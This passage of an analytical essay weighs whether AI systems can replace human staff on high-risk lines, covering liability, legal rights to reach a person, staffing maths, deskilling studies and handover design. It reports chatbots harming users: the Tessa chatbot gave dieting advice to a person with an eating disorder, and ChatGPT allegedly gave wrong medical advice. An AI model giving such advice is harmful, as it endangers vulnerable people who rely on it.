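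American courts haven't agreed on whether software counts as a product, a question raised by a pending case in which no clinician was involved. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's wrong medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. If a doctor had approved the advice, OpenAI could have argued that the doctor should have caught the mistake.

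### The moral crumple zone

Developers therefore have a legal reason to want a person in the loop, even one who can't do much. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas the nearest operator, by taking the blame, protects the technology and the company behind it.

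One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Many accounts nevertheless blamed the operators.

Copenhagen's dispatchers risked the same treatment because they were legally liable for mistakes but had no clear rule on when to follow the software. Green criticizes oversight rules partly because of this danger.

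According to this objection, the argument from responsibility can defeat its own purpose. If organisations add a person mainly so that somebody can answer for the outcome, that person may be punished while those who chose the system avoid scrutiny. The objection doesn't apply to a doctor who has the authority, information and time to change the outcome, because such a doctor can fairly answer for it.

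An employer could also promise in writing to bear the liability whenever staff followed its procedures for using the system, which would give the employer a reason to make sure the procedures work. Responsibility is a good argument for naming, before a system goes live, the people who will answer for it, but a poor argument for putting a person in every conversation.

### A separate claim to reach a person

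The caller's claim to reach a person is separate from the question of responsibility. It includes being heard by someone who can understand what is at stake, contesting a decision, and explaining why a rule doesn't fit. For example, a bank's system may correctly apply its rules and block a card after unusual payments abroad, but the customer may be stranded there and need to pay a hospital. Better accuracy wouldn't help this customer.

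The claim doesn't require a person to make the first decision. A system can handle a call alone and still respect the claim if the caller knows they are talking to a machine and can ask for a person at any point. Automatic escalation can't replace the caller's ability to ask, because it depends on the system detecting that something is wrong.

Reaching a person isn't enough if that person can't help. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking and learned the approximate bereavement fare, but there was no evidence that the representative mentioned the rule against applying for that fare later. The customer whose card is blocked needs an agent who can unblock it.

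### Rules that grant access

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. If such a decision is based on a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. If it is based on a specific law, as it might be at a public emergency centre, that law must provide safeguards. European data protection authorities expect the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

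In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to an urgency score that dispatchers almost always follow. But organisations normally have a month to respond to a request under Article 22, which is far too long for a caller whose money is leaving their account.

Spain's new customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), prohibits companies from using automated systems as the only way for customers to reach them. Customers can ask for a person at any time during a call or chat, and companies must answer 95% of these requests, on average, in under three minutes. Customers dissatisfied with the agent can ask for a supervisor. Older and disabled callers get priority.

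The law covers utilities, transport, post, telecoms and finance, though the last two follow their own sector's rules first. It also covers other consumer businesses above any one of three size limits, such as 250 workers. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to KPMG (2026).

The 95% target allows long waits when many people need help at once. If a bank receives 10,000 requests in a month, 500 of them can take longer than three minutes, and all 500 could come on the evening of a large fraud attack. The law requires agents to have suitable training, but its provisions on personal service don't require them to have the power to change a decision.

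California has the strongest general rule in the United States. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) records that the bill became law on 28 September. Large private businesses must offer a person within 15 minutes of a request or face penalties of up to $10,000. The May version applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, exempted certain utilities and required only "a good faith effort", according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1609* (2026). Government Technology reports that the bill's author first proposed five minutes and that lobbyists at one point asked for an hour.

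Federal proposals have not got as far. The U.S. Congress' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) would require businesses to disclose the use of AI at the start of a call and, if the caller asks, to transfer them immediately to a person in the United States. PolicySoup's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in a Senate committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

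In March 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, proposed call-centre rules and asked whether customers should be able to transfer a call to a centre in the United States (FCC, 2026). A telecoms union replied that the rules should include a right to a human representative, according to Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers*. The last round of comments was due on 22 June (TLP, *FCC Releases Public Notice Announcing Comment Dates for Customer Service Call Centers*, 2026).

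These customer-service rules govern businesses and consumers, so none of them appears to cover a public emergency line. Californians will have a clearer right to speak to a person when they dispute a bill than when a machine answers their call to the police.

### The cost in waiting time

A right to speak to a person lengthens the queue unless the organisation hires more staff. Suppose 80 callers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes six minutes on average. The waits below are based on the same assumptions about random arrivals and handling times as for the supervisors of several conversations.

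| Agents | Mean wait | Answered within 3 minutes | Answered within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.9 minutes | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.2 minutes | 85% | 99.7% |
| 12 | 13 seconds | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Increasing the number of agents from nine to 12 raises staff costs by a third and makes a three-minute limit realistic. With ten agents, even a small surge in demand, from 80 to 90 requests an hour, raises the mean wait from 1.2 minutes to four.

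The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* criticised the five-minute version of the bill for ignoring such fluctuations, which are a main reason why companies use chatbots. It also pointed out that the bill didn't require companies to log their response times, so violations would be hard to prove. This is easy to fix, since phone systems can record waiting times automatically. The higher limit of 15 minutes gives companies much more room for fluctuations, but a customer calling a fraud line can lose everything in that time.

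Some callers need a person more urgently than others. If everyone joins one queue, somebody asking about opening hours can delay a customer who is being robbed. The system could ask callers why they want a person and put urgent cases first, but it would then decide who waits, and its mistakes would affect people who had already asked to avoid it.

### Whether callers prefer a prompt machine

Many people dislike chatbots. "Everybody hates them", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), which is a fair summary of the mood but not a measurement. In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. The survey predates much better systems, and the question didn't include the possibility of a longer wait for a person.

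Online experiments by Evgeny Kagan, Brett Hathaway and Maqbool Dada did include waiting times. Participants chose between queuing for a person and using a chatbot that might fail and pass them on to one. They chose the chatbot more often when it performed better, but less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. Much of their reluctance came from the risk of having to go through two stages, and some from a dislike of algorithms. They also chose the chatbot less often when the stakes were higher.

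The stakes in such experiments are small payments, so the results are only a rough guide to how a caller who fears for someone's life would behave. They suggest that more people would ask for a person on a high-risk line than on an ordinary one, so the operator of a high-risk line should plan for more staff. They also suggest that telling callers how long each option will take could make the machine more acceptable, as it did in the experiments.

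Callers can often get immediate help from a machine while they wait for a person. On a fraud line, the system could hold the suspicious payment at once and keep the customer's place in the queue for an agent, who would hear the full story and decide whether to release the money. A hold is usually easy to reverse, and the customer would lose little if the suspicion proved wrong. On an emergency line with no free dispatcher, the system could ask for the address and start CPR instructions while it keeps trying to reach one.

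## The argument that people must stay able to take over

A caller can ask for a person only if the organisation still has people who can do the job. That need is the basis of a further argument against full replacement, which applies even to a system that makes fewer mistakes than people do:

1. Every system sometimes breaks down or meets a case outside its scope.
2. In a high-risk setting, a person then has to take over at once.
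3. Taking over requires practised skill and enough people on shift.
4. Full replacement ends the practice and removes the people.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, since even an excellent model needs servers, phone lines and power. Whether the other premises hold depends on how quickly a failure causes harm and how quickly people lose their skills.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves operators mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation makes people worse at both tasks.

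Unused skills fade. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and has to take over just when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge mentions a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. A dispatch centre could come to rely on its staff's old skills in the same way. If they cope well with an outage in the system's first year, that is weak evidence that staff will cope in the fifth, when many of them may never have taken an ordinary call.

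Operators also need to know what is going on in the process they may have to take over. In manually controlled plants, some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to step in has only minimal information to act on.

Even highly motivated people can't watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so constant watching doesn't keep them ready to take over. Making operators keep a log may not help, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) discusses Bainbridge's point that someone monitoring a system can't be unskilled, since an unskilled person wouldn't know what to look for. An emergency centre therefore can't save money by replacing its dispatchers with cheaper staff who only watch the system.

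Bainbridge's remedy depends on the speed of the failure. If people have several minutes, they can work out what is wrong and take control. If they have less time, they need responses that practice has made automatic. If a failure does its damage within seconds, another machine has to respond. If no machine can do so reliably and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

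The second premise is weaker when a failure leaves very little time to respond, or plenty. When two aircraft are 20 seconds from losing their safe separation, a controller who hasn't been following them probably can't help, however skilled. At a clinic where the chatbot's messages can wait until morning, nobody needs to take over at once. The argument applies best to failures that leave a few minutes to respond, such as when a caller is reporting a prowler outside or a bank customer is reporting a suspicious payment.

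### Evidence on loss of skill

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience at four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, on days when the clinics did not use the software, they found at least one in 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

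Loss of skill isn't the only possible explanation. The clinics carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

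The results on days with the software also raise doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, less often than before the software arrived, even though such software raised detection in earlier trials. The doctors may have become less attentive on all days, but a change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

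A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres wide.

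| Doctors | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, their results without it were about the same as at the start, so they had neither gained nor lost skill. For the experienced doctors, a drop of about five percentage points, close to the Polish figure, is still within the trial's margin of error. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on skill loss inconsistent, which seems fair.

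People can also learn from software. In the call-centre study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, agents who had used the LLM's suggestions still handled chats faster during an outage than they had before the LLM was introduced. The Kenyan clinicians who worked with AI Consult seemed to learn from its alerts. Neither finding shows how long a dispatcher would keep the ability to question a frightened caller after a system had taken over the calls. The bowel studies are also only a rough guide to this, because spotting a polyp is a visual skill.

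### How high-reliability organisations catch errors

From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with very few accidents. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, as reported in ITU's *Can AI be made trustworthy?*, attributes their success to a "preoccupation with failure". Controllers and power-plant operators constantly look for anomalies and near misses. They treat each one as a sign of a weakness that could cause an accident, and people from different specialisms then look for its cause.

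Suppose the imagined police line's system questions a caller about parking for two minutes before detecting that she can hear an intruder. The police arrive in time, so the monthly report lists the call as a successful transfer. A high-reliability organisation would treat it as a near miss and search other calls for the same delay. The system's operator could do this too, but only if someone who understands emergency calls reads the transcripts.

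These organisations contain errors by letting the person with the most relevant expertise take charge in a crisis, whatever their rank, and by encouraging anyone to speak up about a danger. La Porte's group saw air traffic controllers gather around a colleague handling heavy traffic to watch for conflicts the colleague might miss, which is impossible when a centre has only one controller left on shift.

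Recovery often requires improvisation. If a flood has covered the street signs, a dispatcher may ask callers which shops they can see. Dietterich gave AI systems an A for situational awareness and a B for detecting anomalies, but failing grades for explaining them and for improvising. The failing grades look too harsh for the LLMs of late 2026, though an LLM that can think of a workaround may still lack permission to use it.

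Differences between people help as well. *The ironies of human factors* calls human variability "an indispensable asset", although engineers usually want consistency. If a system misunderstands a local name for a housing estate, it will probably misunderstand every caller who uses that name. Among 20 dispatchers, someone is likely to know the name and tell the others.

The Berkeley studies describe organisations with good safety records, so they can't prove which habits produced those records. Some organisations with the same habits may have had accidents. But it is hard to see how an organisation could recover from an unfamiliar failure if nobody in it knew the work.

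### A handover, step by step

In a handover, the system passes a conversation and its context to a person. Suppose a woman calls the police line about a burglary and then whispers that somebody is upstairs.

The escalation threshold, a fixed rule about certain words, or a request from the caller can trigger the handover. Tarre (2026) reports in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* that Commonwealth Bank of Australia's new platform passes a conversation to a specialist when it detects vulnerability in the customer's language. This could miss a customer who sounds calm because a fraudster is coaching them on another phone. On the police line, a late trigger delays the handover, and the woman may have to stop talking before anyone picks up.

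The system then has to tell her what is happening, for example, "I'm connecting you to a dispatcher. Stay on the line if it's safe." It shouldn't drop the call until the dispatcher has answered. If it says it has passed on her details, she may assume the dispatcher knows about the person upstairs and not mention them again.

Meanwhile, the dispatcher receives a summary. "Burglary, 14 Mill Road" is quick to read but doesn't mention the intruder or that the caller is whispering. A better summary would begin with the danger, quote her words, "there's somebody upstairs", and mark the address as unconfirmed if she hadn't repeated it. Otherwise, the dispatcher sees the speech recogniser's guess presented as fact. Commonwealth Bank's specialists get an automatic summary and an AI assistant that suggests responses. If the assistant works from a faulty summary, its suggestions will probably repeat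 the fault.

Finally, the dispatcher checks the facts the response depends on. "Where are you?" is safer than "Are you at 14 Mill Road?" because a frightened caller may accept a wrong address. "What's happening now?" also reveals any changes since the system wrote its summary. These questions take a few seconds and make the caller repeat herself, which people dislike, so the dispatcher should check only the address and the danger before sending help.

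Hospitals have tested a similar routine for the end of a doctor's shift. In I-PASS, a programme that Amy Starmer and colleagues studied at nine North American children's hospitals in 2014, the departing doctor starts with how ill the patient is, then gives a summary, a list of tasks and a plan for what might go wrong. The incoming doctor repeats the main points. Medical errors fell by 23% after the hospitals introduced the programme, and handovers took no longer. The study had no comparison group over the same period, and the programme included training, so the fall can't all be attributed to the repetition. A dialogue system could easily follow the same order and ask the dispatcher to confirm the address aloud while the caller listens.

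None of these steps works if the system crashes. The dispatcher then gets no summary, and every caller arrives at once. In May 2026, Commonwealth Bank's self-service messaging resolved 84.6% of its conversations from start to finish, by the bank's count. If a centre automated that share of its work and kept only enough staff for the other 15.4%, an outage would leave those staff with 6.5 times their normal number of conversations. Copenhagen's dispatchers didn't have this problem when their software went down, because they were answering every call anyway.

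### Replacements that organisations reversed

In spring 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline after more than 20 years and "begin to pivot" to Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. When Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa, it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned, according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). This is ordinary dieting advice, but it is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots and acknowledged that the chatbot "may have given" harmful information, as Morris (2023) reports in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*.

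NEDA says that Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had changed it without the charity's knowledge. The researchers who built Tessa had given it only prewritten replies, but in 2022 Cass added a feature that could generate new ones. Cass says that NEDA's contract covered the change. The charity had also received a complaint in October 2022 about Tessa's advice on "healthy" snacks. Cass says this advice came from the prewritten replies, but the researchers deny having written it.

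NEDA later said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa were separate decisions. Either way, tens of thousands of people a year had used the helpline, and no volunteers were left to take over when Tessa failed. NEDA could switch off Tessa in a day, but it then had only a screening tool and a map of other services to offer.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing a voice bot. It withdrew the cuts the following month and told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank didn't say that the bot had given wrong answers. It apologised to the workers, who could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave with redundancy pay.

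Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the Finance Sector Union disagreed about whether the bot had reduced the work. The bank claimed the bot had cut calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The union said in *WIN* that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones.

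Even the bank's own figure hardly justified the cuts. Information Age puts the bank's contact-centre staff at 2,400, and Tarre reports about 50,000 phone calls a day. That is roughly 100 calls per worker in a five-day week, so 2,000 calls would occupy about 20 people, not 45. This is only a rough check using numbers from different reports, but the bank could have done a better one before announcing the cuts.

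Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most famous example of a company reversing its move from human agents to AI, though the reversal was small. In 2024, it said its chatbot was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. But Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the company had recruited only two freelance agents at that point, and a spokesperson said it was "very much still AI-first".

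### Replacements that lasted

Klarna's chatbot still handled two thirds of customer inquiries after the supposed reversal, according to CX Dive. In autumn 2025, Siemiatkowski said it did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, CX Dive later reported. But the company's spending on customer service and operations rose from $51 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $58 million a year later, according to Klarna (2026). A growing company may well spend more even if each inquiry costs less, so the increase doesn't show that the chatbot had failed.

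Commonwealth Bank also continued to automate, and by July 2026 the platform it had built with Microsoft was handling more than two million voice and message conversations a month. The bank's 84.6% figure is the share of conversations that ended within the messaging channel, so it doesn't measure how many customers got the right answer.

These systems have replaced a great deal of human work, but both companies kept staff who could take over from the software. The engineer and writer Gergely Orosz, who tested Klarna's chatbot in 2024, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him on, and he called it "basically" a filter in front of customer support. Most of the conversations also had modest stakes. An emergency centre can't make up for a bad week of service with apologies and refunds, as a payments company can. The lasting cases are therefore good evidence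 that software can take over routine conversations, but they do little to show that a high-risk line can do without people.

### Drills and rotation instead of a person in every conversation

The Polish doctors used software that assisted them without replacing anyone. If it weakened their skills, the argument's objection to replacing people also applies to assisting them.

How much practice people get depends on what the software leaves them to do. Copenhagen's dispatchers questioned every caller themselves and usually reached their own conclusions, so they kept practising. A doctor who only approves a chatbot's drafts still practises judging a written case but no longer practises taking a history. If the chatbot failed, the doctor would have to take histories again and would be as out of practice at it as if the clinic had automated the whole interview.

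Simulation and rotation might preserve skills without putting a person in every conversation. Airline pilots rarely experience an engine failure, but they regularly practise one in a simulator. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A simple simulator is enough to teach how the process behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses.

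Rotation alone gives dispatchers too little practice with rare emergencies. If the police line sent a random tenth of its 100,000 yearly calls straight to dispatchers, about ten of those calls would be emergencies, so each dispatcher in a team of 20 would get one every two years on average. They would stay familiar with ordinary callers but would need simulated calls to practise for an intruder or a cardiac arrest. If the system is better than the dispatchers, rotation also gives worse help to the callers who reach a person so that others can be safer during an outage.

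The Polish results are another reason to be cautious about rotation. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, which is more practice than most rotation schemes would offer. If their skills did decline, this regular practice wasn't enough to prevent it. Perhaps they were less attentive when working without the software, in which case feedback on what they had missed might help more than extra practice.

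When a server fails, a second system could take over faster than any person, and it would not lose skill through disuse. It helps less with unusual calls, which both systems may misunderstand. Two systems can also fail together if they depend on the same phone network or data centre.

The argument therefore requires people on shift who can take over, though not a person in every conversation. Simulation can keep dispatchers skilled, but someone still has to be there to answer calls during an outage. Paying staff only to wait for an outage would use up much of the money the system saves, so it makes sense for them to have other work they can drop. In centres that answer both emergency and non-emergency calls, 911 dispatchers can take over the non-emergency line when its automated system fails, and they practise on harder calls every day. If such a centre later automated the 911 line too, it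 would lose the staff who back up the non-emergency system.
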